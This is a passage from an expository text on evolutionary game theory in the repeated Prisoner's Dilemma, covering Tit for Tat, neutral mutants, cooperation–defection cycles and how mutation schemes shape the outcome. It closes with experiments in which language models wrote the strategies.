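Ioannou and Nompelis also report cooperation reciprocity, the share of accessible states that respond to cooperation with cooperation, and defection reciprocity, the share that respond to defection with defection. In the last error-free generation, these were 0.47 and 0.83. Hoffmann's figures for Miller, 44 and 70 percent, appear to be the same two measures.

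It seems odd that cooperative populations should answer cooperation with cooperation less than half the time. The explanation is that the measure counts states and ignores how often the automaton is in them. The automaton that won most often in the error-free runs shows this. It has six accessible states, two cooperating and four defecting. Once it starts to punish, it defects for at least four rounds, and it then waits for the opponent to cooperate before it goes back. Its reciprocity values, 0.50 and 0.83, fit the following answers:

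| States | Number | Answer to cooperation | Answer to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | 2 | both cooperate | one cooperates, one defects |
| Defecting, during the first three rounds of punishment | 3 | all defect | all defect |
| Defecting, waiting for the opponent to cooperate | 1 | cooperates | defects |

Three of the six states answer cooperation with cooperation, and five answer defection with defection. Two copies of this automaton still cooperate in every round, because they never leave the two cooperating states. The four punishment states, which they never enter, lower cooperation reciprocity to one half.

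In randomly generated automata, a transition is as likely to lead to a cooperating state as to a defecting one, so both measures start at 0.5. After evolution, cooperation reciprocity was still close to 0.5, at 0.44 in Miller's populations and 0.47 in the later ones. Defection reciprocity had risen to 0.70 and 0.83, so selection had mainly changed how the automata respond to defection.

Coevolution did not favour permanent punishment. None of the most common winners in Ioannou and Nompelis's treatments had a terminal state, which an automaton can never leave, and triggers were rare in Miller's populations. Yet Grim Trigger had the best average in Wolfram's fixed field of two-state machines. The difference probably arises because mutation steadily introduces automata that defect once but can otherwise cooperate. One example is the mutant of Tit for Tat that starts in state 5. Grim Trigger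 responds to its opening defection by defecting forever, and both end up with 1 point per round. Tit for Tat alternates defections with the same mutant and still averages 2.5 points per round.

### Whether the cooperators needed punishment

Miller's results do not support cooperation among automata that ignore the past, because every automaton meets every other and so the earlier proof against such cooperation applies. Smucker and colleagues likewise conclude that cooperation could not have evolved in the experiments of Axelrod and Miller without strategies that return defection for defection. They contrast this with their own model, in which players may refuse a partner and unconditional cooperators can hold out against defectors.

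The results support the claim that punishment can arise without a designer. The first generation's tables were random, and the share of states that punish rose because automata with such states scored better.

Still, Miller chose conditions that favor punishment. His matches lasted 150 rounds, and Smucker and colleagues remark that cooperation evolves without much trouble when matches are this long relative to the size of the population and the memory of the players. In the example of one Tit for Tat among 19 defectors, where each player also plays its own copy, Tit for Tat outscores the defectors only if matches last at least 12 rounds. At 11 rounds it earns 223 points and each defector earns 224. The experiments show that retaliation evolves where it raises a player's score, which depends largely on the length of the match.

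The remaining possibility is that cooperators can punish but never punish one another. This is nearly right when reporting is perfect. Established cooperators stay in their cooperating states when they meet, and use their punishment states against mutants.

Under imperfect reporting, even faithful partners are sometimes reported as defecting. Two automata that play 150 rounds receive 300 reports between them, and if 5 percent are false, only about one match in five million passes without a false report. An automaton that reacts to every reported defection will therefore punish a faithful partner in practically every match, and one that waits for two reported defections in a row will do so in about three matches out of ten. The cooperators in Miller's noisy treatment regularly punished each other for defections that had never happened, which is probably why cooperation fell although no defecting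 strategies had evolved.

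## Why no automaton stays in place: neutral mutants and cycles

Miller's and Ioannou's error-free populations ended up cooperating, but only a long run can show whether cooperation lasts. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that David Fogel's automata evolved cooperation in runs of 200 to 1,000 generations, too few to show whether it would later collapse. Kristian Lindgren ran a similar model for up to 90,000 generations, and cooperation repeatedly broke down and came back. Game theory gives a reason to expect this, since without errors no strategy for the repeated game can resist every sequence of mutants.

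### Two conditions for evolutionary stability

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that plays it drives out every rare mutant. For every possible mutant, one of two conditions must hold:

1. The strategy scores more against its own copy than the mutant scores against the strategy.
2. Those two scores are equal, but the strategy scores more against the mutant than the mutant does against its own copy.

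A rare mutant meets residents nearly all the time, so whether it spreads usually depends on its score against them. If that score equals what residents earn against each other, the outcome depends on the mutant's few matches against other mutants.

In matches of 200 rounds, Tit for Tat earns 600 points against its own copy and Always Defect earns 204 against Tit for Tat, so the first condition holds against Always Defect. Always Cooperate also earns 600 against Tit for Tat, so the second condition applies, and Tit for Tat would have to earn more against Always Cooperate than Always Cooperate earns against itself. Both earn 600, so Always Cooperate is a neutral mutant and Tit for Tat is not evolutionarily stable.

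Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no strategy is evolutionarily stable if it does not randomise. García and van Veelen credit Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein with the result three years earlier. The simplest way to show this is to build a neutral mutant for any given automaton. Two copies of an automaton always play the same sequence of moves against each other, so most possible histories never occur. The mutant plays the same moves along that sequence but does something different after a history that never occurs. All four scores in the two conditions for evolutionary stability are then equal, so neither condition holds.

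Always Defect also has neutral mutants. Suspicious Tit for Tat defects in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. In a population of Always Defect, it defects in every round and earns the same 200 points as the residents.

Neutral mutants would hardly matter if they behaved like the resident against everyone. But they can do better against a third strategy. Here are the scores (row against column) of Tit for Tat, Suspicious Tit for Tat and Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row:

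| | Tit for Tat | Tit for Two Tats | Suspicious Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 600 | 600 | 500 |
| **Tit for Two Tats** | 600 | 600 | 597 |
| **Suspicious Tit for Tat** | 500 | 602 | 200 |

Tit for Tat retaliates against the opening defection of Suspicious Tit for Tat, and the two take turns defecting for the rest of the match. Tit for Two Tats ignores that defection, so it and Suspicious Tit for Tat both cooperate from round two on. In a population of Tit for Tat, neither of these mutants has an advantage alone. If both are present in small numbers, Tit for Two Tats scores more than Tit for Tat and spreads. Boyd and Lorberbaum concluded that Axelrod's case for the evolution of reciprocity, which relied partly on the stability of reciprocal strategies, was weaker than it looked.

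Their result depends on players making no errors. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that some pure strategies are evolutionarily stable when players make mistakes, because mistakes bring about histories that would otherwise never occur. Without errors, a strategy can be at most neutrally stable, meaning that no rare mutant does strictly better than the resident. Infinitely many strategies meet this weaker condition when matches are long enough, and they range from full defection to full cooperation.

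### Why an unused punishment state decays

Seven elements in Ioannou's string affect how Tit for Tat plays, but only three affect its score while everyone cooperates. The other four determine what happens after a defection, so a mutation in any of them leaves the score at 600, and selection cannot remove it.

If a mutation changes Tit for Tat's action in state 1 from defect to cooperate, the automaton still has two states but always cooperates. In Ioannou's procedure, about 3 percent of the mutated copies of Tit for Tat have this change and no other that affects play (0.04 × 0.96⁶). With ten mutated copies per generation, a population of Tit for Tat produces one of these cooperators about every three generations.

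The mutant then spreads or dies out by chance. Because it scores the same as the other automata, its share is as likely to rise as to fall, and its expected share remains 1/N in a population of N automata. If p is the probability that its share reaches one half before it dies out, then p × ½ = 1/N, so p = 2/N. In a population of 100, that is 2 percent. Each mutant's chance is smaller in a larger population, but more mutants arise in each generation. The two effects cancel out, so size alone does not protect the punishment state.

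Defectors do give the punishment state some value. If 1 percent of the population plays Always Defect, Tit for Tat earns about 0.01 points per round more than Always Cooperate, an advantage of a third of a percent. But in a population of 100, an advantage well below 1 percent has little effect compared with random variation between generations. Punishment therefore decays most easily when defectors are rare.

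### One turn of the cycle

The three strategies Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate are enough to produce a full cycle. The calculation below again uses 200-round matches.

**From defection to Tit for Tat.** Suppose a share y of a large population plays Tit for Tat and the rest play Always Defect. Tit for Tat earns 600y + 199(1 − y) points per match on average, and Always Defect earns 204y + 200(1 − y). Tit for Tat earns more when 397y > 1, or when its share is above about 0.25 percent.

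**From Tit for Tat to Always Cooperate.** Once the defectors are gone, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate both earn 600 points in every match, so Always Cooperate can spread by drift.

In a population of Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate, a rare Always Defect earns more than the cooperators when Tit for Tat's share, y, is below 400/796, or about 50 percent. Always Defect earns 204y + 1000(1 − y) points per match, while the cooperators earn 600.

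Always Defect cannot invade a population of Tit for Tat by itself, but it can invade indirectly once enough Always Cooperate has drifted in.

The next table shows such an invasion in a very large population in which automata reproduce in proportion to their scores. Drift has already reduced Tit for Tat to 20 percent of the population when the first defectors appear.

| Generation | Tit for Tat | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Average payoff per round |
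|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 2.98 |
| 10 | 19% | 58% | 23% | 2.59 |
| 14 | 18% | 28% | 54% | 1.89 |
| 18 | 24% | 6% | 70% | 1.31 |
| 21 | 48% | 3% | 49% | 1.56 |
| 25 | 92% | 3% | 5% | 2.82 |

The defectors spread as long as they find unconditional cooperators to exploit, but by generation 18 few of those are left. Defectors then earn little more than 1 point per round, while Tit for Tat still earns 3 whenever it meets a cooperator. After 25 generations Tit for Tat makes up 92 percent of the population, far more than when the defectors arrived. The invasion has removed nearly all the unconditional cooperators and so restored the population's ability to punish. Drift can then start to weaken that ability again.

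The recovery in the table depends on some Tit for Tat surviving. If Always Cooperate has replaced every retaliator, the defectors take over completely, and recovery has to wait until mutation produces Tit for Tat again. Even if no automaton plays against itself, two Tit for Tat players are enough to outscore the defectors in any population of fewer than 394.

### Every equilibrium has a way out

Van Veelen (2012), in *Robustness against indirect invasions*, distinguished neutrally stable strategies whose neutral mutants are harmless from those whose neutral mutants can let in a third strategy. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no strategies of the first kind if matches are likely enough to continue, so for any equilibrium, some neutral mutant can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage.

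A neutral mutant can make it possible for defection to invade. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) builds one by redirecting the resident's transitions so that a defection by the opponent has the same effect as cooperation. In general, the mutant keeps the resident's states and actions but always moves to the state the resident would enter against its own copy. It is neutral because it makes the same moves as the resident against both residents and other mutants, but it no longer reacts to its opponent. If its fixed sequence of moves includes any cooperation, Always Defect does better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself, and can invade once the mutant is common enough. For Tit for Tat or Grim Trigger, this mutant is Always Cooperate.

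García and van Veelen illustrate the path from Always Defect to cooperation with two mutants. The first, Suspicious Tit for Tat, is neutral among defectors but responds to cooperation. The second, Cooperate Tit for Tat, cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent. It loses a little more against Always Defect than Tit for Tat does, but against Suspicious Tit for Tat it loses only the first round, and both cooperate from round two on.

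How much drift these paths require depends on the length of the match. The next table compares matches of 200 rounds with the conditions in García and van Veelen's simulations. In those simulations, another round follows with probability ¾, so matches last four rounds on average, and the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 4 instead of 5.

| | 200 rounds | Four rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
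| Tit for Tat spreads among Always Defect when its share is above | 0.25% | 17% |
| Always Defect spreads among cooperators when the share of Tit for Tat is below | 50% | 44% |
| Cooperate Tit for Tat spreads among Always Defect when the share of Suspicious Tit for Tat is above | 0.5% | 26% |

The detour through Suspicious Tit for Tat is hardly necessary in long matches, but in short ones it is the easier route, even though it requires a share of 26 percent rather than 17. Tit for Tat scores lower than the defectors until it reaches 17 percent, so it would have to grow against selection. Suspicious Tit for Tat is not selected against and can reach 26 percent by drift alone. By the argument used for the punishment state, a single copy in a population of 1,000 has about a 0.4 percent chance of doing so.

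The theorem applies to strategies of any size, including those that are not automata, so a longer memory does not protect a strategy. Some histories still never occur when a more complex retaliator plays its own copy, and a mutant can behave differently after those histories.

### Finding the steps in a simulation

Such paths provably exist, but evolving populations may not take them. The required mutants could be so rare among all possible automata that other events end cooperation first. García and van Veelen therefore developed a way to classify the changes in a simulated population.

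The simulation starts with a population of one-state Always Defect automata. In each generation, it pairs the automata at random for one match. It then fills each place in the next generation with a copy of an automaton drawn with probability proportional to its score, and about one copy in 10,000 mutates. Automata can grow to any number of states.

Mutants keep appearing and dying out. To avoid counting every small change as a transition, García and van Veelen describe the population by the fewest strategies that make up 90 percent of it, in order of frequency. A population with 65 percent A, 30 percent B and 5 percent C counts as AB. If the description changes from A to AB, BA, B and then BC, their program checks the scores and records an indirect invasion if B was neutral against A and C had an advantage against B. Several neutral mutants in a row count as parts of the same invasion. If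 a mutant with a disadvantage pushes the population out of A by chance, the program records a different kind of exit.

The program also has to know whether A was an equilibrium in the first place. It cannot compare A with infinitely many alternatives, so it calculates the highest score that any opponent could get. Take Tit for Tat in their game, and let V(c) and V(d) be the most an opponent can still earn when Tit for Tat is in its cooperating or defecting state:

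- V(c) is the larger of 3 + ¾V(c), from cooperating, and 4 + ¾V(d), from defecting.
- V(d) is the larger of 0 + ¾V(c), from cooperating, and 1 + ¾V(d), from defecting.

The solution is V(c) = 12 and V(d) = 9. Twelve points over an average of four rounds is 3 per round, which is what Tit for Tat earns against itself. No opponent can earn more against Tit for Tat, so it is an equilibrium. Always Cooperate is not an equilibrium, because the best opponent earns 4 per round against it, more than the 3 it earns against itself.

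Large populations spent nearly all their time in equilibria, but no equilibrium lasted. In García and van Veelen's experiments, indirect invasions made up more than 80 percent of the transitions in populations larger than 500, and up to 100 percent in populations of 1,000. In smaller populations, mutants with lower scores more often succeed by luck. These percentages depend somewhat on the 90 percent threshold. With a much higher threshold, every passing mutant would count as a transition, and with a much lower one, the program would miss lasting mixtures of two strategies. The equilibrium test also works only when a single strategy dominates.

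### How long each stage lasts

A population that cycles can still cooperate most of the time. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studies Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate in finite populations with mutation. Tit for Tat's payoff is slightly reduced because it is more complicated than the other two. This makes Always Defect the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only one in which a player who changes strategy always scores lower. Standard theory for infinite populations therefore predicts permanent defection. The finite populations instead moved from Always Defect to Tit for Tat, then to Always Cooperate and back, and under some conditions they spent almost all their time at Tit for Tat.

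A calculation without the cost shows how this can happen. It assumes a population of 100 in which one automaton at a time is replaced with a copy of another, chosen with probability proportional to its score. Mutations are so rare that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next appears. The chances of a takeover are as follows.

| Resident | Mutant that replaces it | Chance that a single mutant takes over | Share of time as resident |
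|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | Tit for Tat | 9.5% | 9% |
| Tit for Tat | Always Cooperate | 1% | 89% |
| Always Cooperate | Always Defect | 41% | 2% |

Each resident automaton appears once per cycle and stays until a mutant replaces it. Tit for Tat stays longest because only a neutral mutant can replace it, and each neutral mutant has a one in a hundred chance of doing so.

The result depends heavily on the first row. In a model with errors, Baek and colleagues found that a single Tit for Tat takes over a population of 100 defectors with a probability of only 1.3 percent, barely above the 1 percent of a neutral mutant. If 1.3 percent replaced the 9.5 percent in the first row and the other numbers stayed the same, defection would take up about 43 percent of the time. The population would go through the same cycle but cooperate much less.

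### Cycles without chance

Drift needs a finite population, because in an infinite one chance events average out. Cycles can occur in infinite populations too, if mutation continually supplies new strategies. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2014) models the same three strategies with differential equations. A strategy's share grows if it scores above the population's average and shrinks if it scores below. Matches are endless, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

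Without mutation or any deduction from Tit for Tat's payoff, defectors die out from nearly every starting population and leave a mixture of Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate, much as in the 25 generations above. If Tit for Tat loses any amount c per round, however small, Always Cooperate steadily displaces it, and defectors then take over for good. Tit for Tat outscores the defectors around it only if its share of the population is above c/2, and by then its share has fallen below that.

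Toupo and colleagues let one strategy mutate into one other with a small probability μ. For suitable values of μ and the cost c, the population settles into a limit cycle, a loop that it keeps repeating and returns to after small disturbances. They found such cycles for all six possible directions of mutation, including those that never produce Tit for Tat. In one example, 8 percent of the offspring of Always Defect became Always Cooperate and c was 0.04. Apart from brief spikes of defectors, almost the whole population played Always Cooperate or Tit for Tat.

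The cycles exist even for arbitrarily small costs and mutation rates, as long as the two are in the right proportion. But a cycle does not always attract every population. When Tit for Tat can only turn into Always Cooperate, for instance, full defection is also stable, so the starting mixture determines whether the population settles into defection or keeps returning to cooperation. When all three strategies can turn into one another, there are values of c and μ at which every population ends up in the cycle. Toupo and colleagues suspect that some such cycle exists for any pattern of mutation, but they have not proved it.

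### When the last round is known

Cooperation can recur even in the finitely repeated game, where the only equilibrium outcome is that both players always defect. In *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Lindgren and Verendel (2013) studied an infinite population with continual mutation and found that the result depends on which strategies can appear. One of their examples has ten rounds and payoffs of 1.33 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited.

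For a ten-round game, the simple set has eleven strategies. Each cooperates for a fixed number of rounds, from zero to ten, and then defects, but if the opponent defects earlier, it defects from then on. In a population that cooperates in all ten rounds, strategies that defect in the last round do better and spread. Strategies that defect in the last two rounds then replace them, and so on until everyone defects from the start. Cooperation returns only if the mutation rate is high enough for cooperative strategies to build up. Lindgren and Verendel proved that a population dominated by defectors is stable for this set whenever mutation is rare enough.

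The extended set adds two types, followers and convincers. Followers defect in the first round but switch to cooperation if the opponent cooperated. Convincers cooperate in the first two rounds, whatever the opponent does in the first. After that, both play like the strategies in the simple set. The extended set still has no equilibrium with cooperation, but at low mutation rates cooperation kept coming back.

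Followers and Convincers have the same roles as Suspicious Tit for Tat and Cooperate Tit for Tat. Among defectors, a Follower defects in all ten rounds and earns 2 points, like everyone else, so Followers can build up. A Convincer earns 1.6 points against a defector. If it defects only in the last round, it earns 9.33 against a Follower that would cooperate to the end. Convincers do better than defectors once about 5 percent of the population are such Followers. Strategies from the simple set would need a smaller share, about 3 percent, to start cooperation among themselves, but until then they lose points against defectors, so selection keeps them rare.

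At low mutation rates, cooperation recurs only if the gain from exploiting a cooperator is fairly small and the payoff for mutual defection is fairly low, though longer games widen the range of payoffs that allow this. Even within that range, the cooperative phases take up a shrinking share of the cycle as mutation becomes rarer, because Followers take longer to build up. As the mutation rate approaches zero, the population still cycles but spends almost all its time defecting.

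### Stability as a long-run average

Cooperation among these automata can be stable only in the sense that its long-run average is high. The 2010 working paper *In and out of equilibrium*, an earlier version of the proof that populations can leave every equilibrium, adds that the paths out of equilibrium generally lead both to more and to less cooperation. It predicts that populations will on average be somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative.

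The level of cooperation depends on the game. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, note that high levels of cooperation evolve only if the benefit of receiving cooperation is large enough relative to the cost of giving it, and that the required ratio depends on the strategies' memory length. Defection can also last much longer in García and van Veelen's short matches, because Tit for Tat must make up 17 percent of a defecting population to spread there, compared with 0.25 percent in matches of 200 rounds.

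A population can have a high average payoff even if it cycles between cooperation and defection. In the three-strategy example, a population of 100 alternates between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting, yet its payoff averages about 2.8 points per round over time. That is close to the 2.85 in Ioannou and Nompelis's last generation, which is an average over 40 runs and so could come from either steady cooperation or cycles. Telling them apart requires following single runs for a long time.

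Cycles also include periods of cooperation without punishment, when Always Cooperate has taken over. Everyone then earns 3 points per round, and no automaton can retaliate. In the three-strategy example, these periods take up about 2 percent of the time and usually end when mutation produces the first few defectors. Nearly all the cooperation in the long-run average comes from periods when the population plays Tit for Tat.

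## Where new strategies come from, and how that changes the outcome

In the three-strategy cycle, a population of 100 spent 89 percent of its time at Tit for Tat. That figure assumes that each resident strategy produces the mutant that will replace it at the same rate. The modeler, not the rules of the game, decides which mutants can arise and how likely each one is, including how often Tit for Tat mutates into Always Cooperate or Always Defect into Tit for Tat. That choice can turn a mostly cooperative population into a mostly defecting one.

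### One change away from Tit for Tat

A two-state automaton with a fixed starting state has six entries, and each entry has two possible values. A mutation that changes one entry of Tit for Tat therefore has six possible results:

| Entry changed | Resulting strategy |
|---|---|
| Action in the cooperating state | Always Defect |
| Action in the defecting state | Always Cooperate |
| Cooperating state, next state after cooperation | Never cooperates twice in a row |
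| Cooperating state, next state after defection | Always Cooperate |
| Defecting state, next state after cooperation | Grim Trigger |
| Defecting state, next state after defection | Forgiver |

A third of these mutants play Always Cooperate, the neutral mutant that allows defectors to invade. If the program instead drew each mutant at random from the other 25 two-state strategies, only 4 percent would.

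Mutating back from Always Defect to Tit for Tat is much less likely. Twenty tables play Always Defect, and only one of them is a single change away from Tit for Tat. If all 20 are equally common, a mutant of Always Defect plays Tit for Tat with probability 1/20 × 1/6, or 1 in 120. Always Cooperate also has 20 tables, but eight of them are one change away from Always Defect, so by the same calculation a mutant of Always Cooperate plays Always Defect with probability 1 in 15.

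These probabilities change the three-strategy cycle. A resident's expected stay is inversely proportional to the product of two chances: that a mutant is of the right kind, and that such a mutant then takes over. The takeover chances below come from the earlier calculation.

| Resident | Replaced by | Chance that a mutant is of this kind | Chance that it takes over | Share of time as resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
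| Always Defect | Tit for Tat | 1/120 | 9.5% | 79% |
| Tit for Tat | Always Cooperate | 1/3 | 1% | 19% |
| Always Cooperate | Always Defect | 1/15 | 41% | 2% |

The payoffs, population size and order of the cycle are the same as before, but cooperation now takes up 21 percent of the time instead of 91. The calculation leaves out the other 23 two-state strategies, some of which, such as Grim Trigger, could also end a period of defection. The true share of cooperation would therefore be higher, but it would still depend on which tables are next to each other.

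### The same strategy in a different notation

Tit for Tat can also be written as a table of responses, and its neighbours then change.

| How Tit for Tat is written | Strategies one change away |
|---|---|
| Opening move and a response to the opponent's last move (3 entries) | Suspicious Tit for Tat, Always Cooperate, "cooperate once, then always defect" |
| Opening move and a response to both players' last moves (5 entries) | Suspicious Tit for Tat, Always Cooperate, Grim Trigger, Forgiver, "never cooperate twice in a row" |
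| Two-state automaton whose starting state can also mutate (7 entries) | The five strategies in the row above and Always Defect |

The contrast with Axelrod's 70-letter strings is larger. To turn Tit for Tat into Always Cooperate, mutation has to change at least four letters, one for each three-round history in which the player cooperated throughout and the opponent has just defected. The string therefore loses its ability to punish gradually, whereas one mutation can remove that ability from the automaton entirely.

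The way strategies are represented also limits which ones are possible. García and van Veelen point out that Fogel's automata, which have at most eight states, cannot represent some of Axelrod's strategies.

### Eight strategies, two mutation schemes

García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, changed only the mutation scheme. They used the eight strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move. A three-digit code gives each strategy's opening move, its response to cooperation and its response to defection, with 0 for cooperate and 1 for defect.

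| Code | Strategy | Two copies together |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | Always Cooperate | Always cooperate |
| 001 | Tit for Tat | Always cooperate |
| 010 | Cooperate, then do the opposite of the opponent's last move | Take turns: both cooperate, then both defect |
| 011 | Cooperate once, then always defect | Defect from round two |
| 100 | Defect once, then always cooperate | Cooperate from round two |
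| 101 | Suspicious Tit for Tat | Always defect |
| 110 | Defect, then do the opposite of the opponent's last move | Take turns: both defect, then both cooperate |
| 111 | Always Defect | Always defect |

García and Traulsen preferred this set of eight strategies to the usual trio of Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Always Defect because the trio is biased toward cooperation. Two of its three strategies always cooperate with their own kind, so a population drifting without selection would already cooperate two thirds of the time. In the larger set, only two of the eight strategies always cooperate with their own kind.

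Under uniform mutation, a mutant is equally likely to be any of the other seven strategies. Bitwise mutation flips one digit, so each strategy has only three possible mutants. Mutations were rare in both cases. García and Traulsen varied the intensity of selection, which is how strongly a player's score affects its chance of being copied.

With uniform mutation, Tit for Tat was by far the most common strategy over a wide range of selection intensities, and Always Defect was the most common only when selection was very strong. With bitwise mutation, Tit for Tat was the most common over a much narrower range, Always Defect overtook it at a much lower intensity, and the population spent substantially less time in full cooperation.

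This is probably because of how the strategies are coded. Tit for Tat is two flips away from Always Defect, so it can no longer appear directly among defectors. Three mutants can, but 011 and 110 lose points by cooperating with defectors, and the third, Suspicious Tit for Tat, has to spread by drift. Meanwhile, Tit for Tat turns into Always Cooperate in one mutation out of three instead of one out of seven. Always Cooperate is three flips away from Always Defect, but this does very little to protect it, because a single flip produces 010, which exploits Always Cooperate from the second round on.

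García and Traulsen also give a general argument about two strategies, A and B. Suppose a single B is 100 times as likely to take over a population of A as a single A is to take over a population of B. If B mutates into A more than 100 times as often as A mutates into B, the population still spends most of its time playing A. Unless selection is infinitely strong, some ratio of mutation rates can offset any disadvantage in the game.

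### When strategies are probabilities

Strategies can also change gradually. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, gave each player a memory-one strategy made up of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A mutation replaced one of these probabilities with a random number between 0 and 1.

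Iliopoulos and colleagues placed 1,024 players on a 32 × 32 grid, with the usual payoffs. In every update, each player played one round against each of its eight neighbours. The program then removed a fraction of the players at random (the replacement rate) and replaced them with offspring of high scorers. In the spatial version the parent was a neighbour of the empty place, and in the well-mixed version it could come from anywhere on the grid. All players started with cooperation probabilities of one half, and a run lasted 500,000 updates. At the end of each run, the researchers traced one player's ancestors back to the start, and they averaged these lines of descent over 80 runs.

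At low mutation and replacement rates, the spatial populations evolved cooperation. The average strategy had these probabilities of cooperating:

| First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

This strategy almost always cooperates after mutual cooperation, but punishes exploitation by cooperating less than a quarter of the time afterward. Two players with exactly these probabilities both cooperate in about 85 percent of rounds and earn about 2.8 points each per round. Always Defect earns about 2.5 against such a player, so the retaliation is just strong enough to make defecting earn less than cooperating.

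Raising the mutation rate switched the population from cooperation to defection. With 1 percent of players replaced per update, the switch came at a mutation rate of about 2.5 percent per number in the spatial version and about 1.5 percent in the well-mixed one. At 2.5 percent, roughly one offspring in eight carries a mutation. When the mutation rate jumped up or down during a run, the population quickly moved to the behaviour typical of the new rate.

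A higher replacement rate had the same effect. It shortens matches, since a pair stops playing when either partner is replaced. A match lasts about 50 rounds on average at a 1 percent replacement rate, but only about five at 10 percent. Iliopoulos and colleagues explain both effects by predictability, because remembering past moves helps a player only if it keeps meeting the kinds of strategies it has adapted to. Results with longer memory support this explanation. Players that remembered two rounds, whose strategies took 21 numbers to specify, kept cooperating at mutation rates per offspring that made one-round players defect. A memory of three rounds further raised the mutation rate at which cooperation survived.

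The kind of mutant mattered as well as the rate. When Iliopoulos and colleagues allowed only cooperation probabilities of 0 and 1, cooperation survived up to a mutation rate of nearly 10 percent. Baek and colleagues found a similar effect when they made mutants with probabilities close to 0 or 1 more common. With errors in one move out of 100, this raised cooperation only slightly, but with errors in one move out of 10,000 it could raise it greatly, especially when cooperating was moderately costly. Their explanation is that uniform draws often produce players who cooperate about half the time and have no chance of lasting.

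More mutation can help cooperation, as Tkadlec and colleagues found. They note that many models assume extremely rare mutation partly to save computing time. When mutation is that rare, a retaliator has to invade alone, whereas more frequent mutation can supply several at once. Iliopoulos and colleagues start from rates already well above zero and show what happens when they rise further, so both findings can hold. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) also reports that mutation helps populations find cooperative equilibria and makes these more robust against neutral mutants.

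### Strategies written by language models

Language models can write new strategies, rather than producing them by random editing or random draws. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write whole strategies in plain language, which ChatGPT-4o then turned into programs. They collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each model and style of prompt. Twelve players, each with one of these attitudes, played matches of 1,000 rounds. In each match, a player used a random strategy from the 25 for its attitude. After every tournament, a copy of a high scorer replaced a random player, until all twelve had the same attitude.

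Many of the cooperative and neutral strategies opened by cooperating and then broadly followed Tit for Tat, so cooperation in these populations also relied on retaliation. Aggressive strategies usually opened by defecting.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models, running each condition 500 times instead of 100. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive players, first for the model's original strategies and then for strategies it had criticised and rewritten.

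| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive at start: original | 4 of 12: rewritten | 8 of 12 aggressive at start: original | 8 of 12: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 | 19 | 66 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 16 | 36 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 23 | 12 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 21 | 24 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 27 | 36 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 4 | 22 | 28 |
| Expected without selection | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

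Aggressive players nearly always did worse than chance, but rewriting the strategies usually helped them. Their victories then lowered the population's payoffs less, because the rewritten strategies cooperate more. Two aggressive players using Claude Sonnet 4.6's original strategies earned 1.0 point per round against each other, compared with 2.4 for the rewritten ones. Adding errors to 10 percent of moves made aggressive outcomes more common for all twelve combinations of newer model and prompt.

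These populations have no mutation, so an attitude that dies out cannot return. The experiments show which attitude wins from a given supply of strategies, but not whether cooperation would later break down through an indirect invasion. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did include mutation. It modelled 512 users who copied the model and attitude chosen by more successful users, and each choice also had a 0.25 percent chance per generation of changing at random. The games were group dilemmas in which players saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not retaliate against a single defector. Selfish strategies made up 81 to 91 percent of the population in groups of 64, depending on the game, and 44 to 82 percent in groups of four.

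A language model can also do the mutating, by repeatedly rewriting a program. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) tested this without selection, using small programs that steer an agent through a grid. In 87 percent of the 300-step chains, more than 93 percent of mutations led back to a program structure that had already occurred. Conventional random mutation did not converge in a comparable way. If the same holds for game strategies, a language model would produce some mutants again and again and others almost never.

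### Whether the mutation scheme decides everything

A sceptic could conclude that a modeller can get any result by choosing the right mutation scheme. The argument about strategies A and B seems to support this, and García and Traulsen add that swapping the codes of two of their eight strategies can make yet another strategy the most common.

The objection is largely right about how much cooperation a model produces. In the three-strategy example, editing one entry of an automaton gave 21 percent cooperation and drawing a strategy at random gave 91 percent, though neither is a strange assumption. But extreme results can require extreme schemes, and some results are impossible. If players reproduce in proportion to their scores, a lone Always Cooperate player among defectors scores zero and leaves no offspring, so the strategy cannot spread however often mutation produces it.

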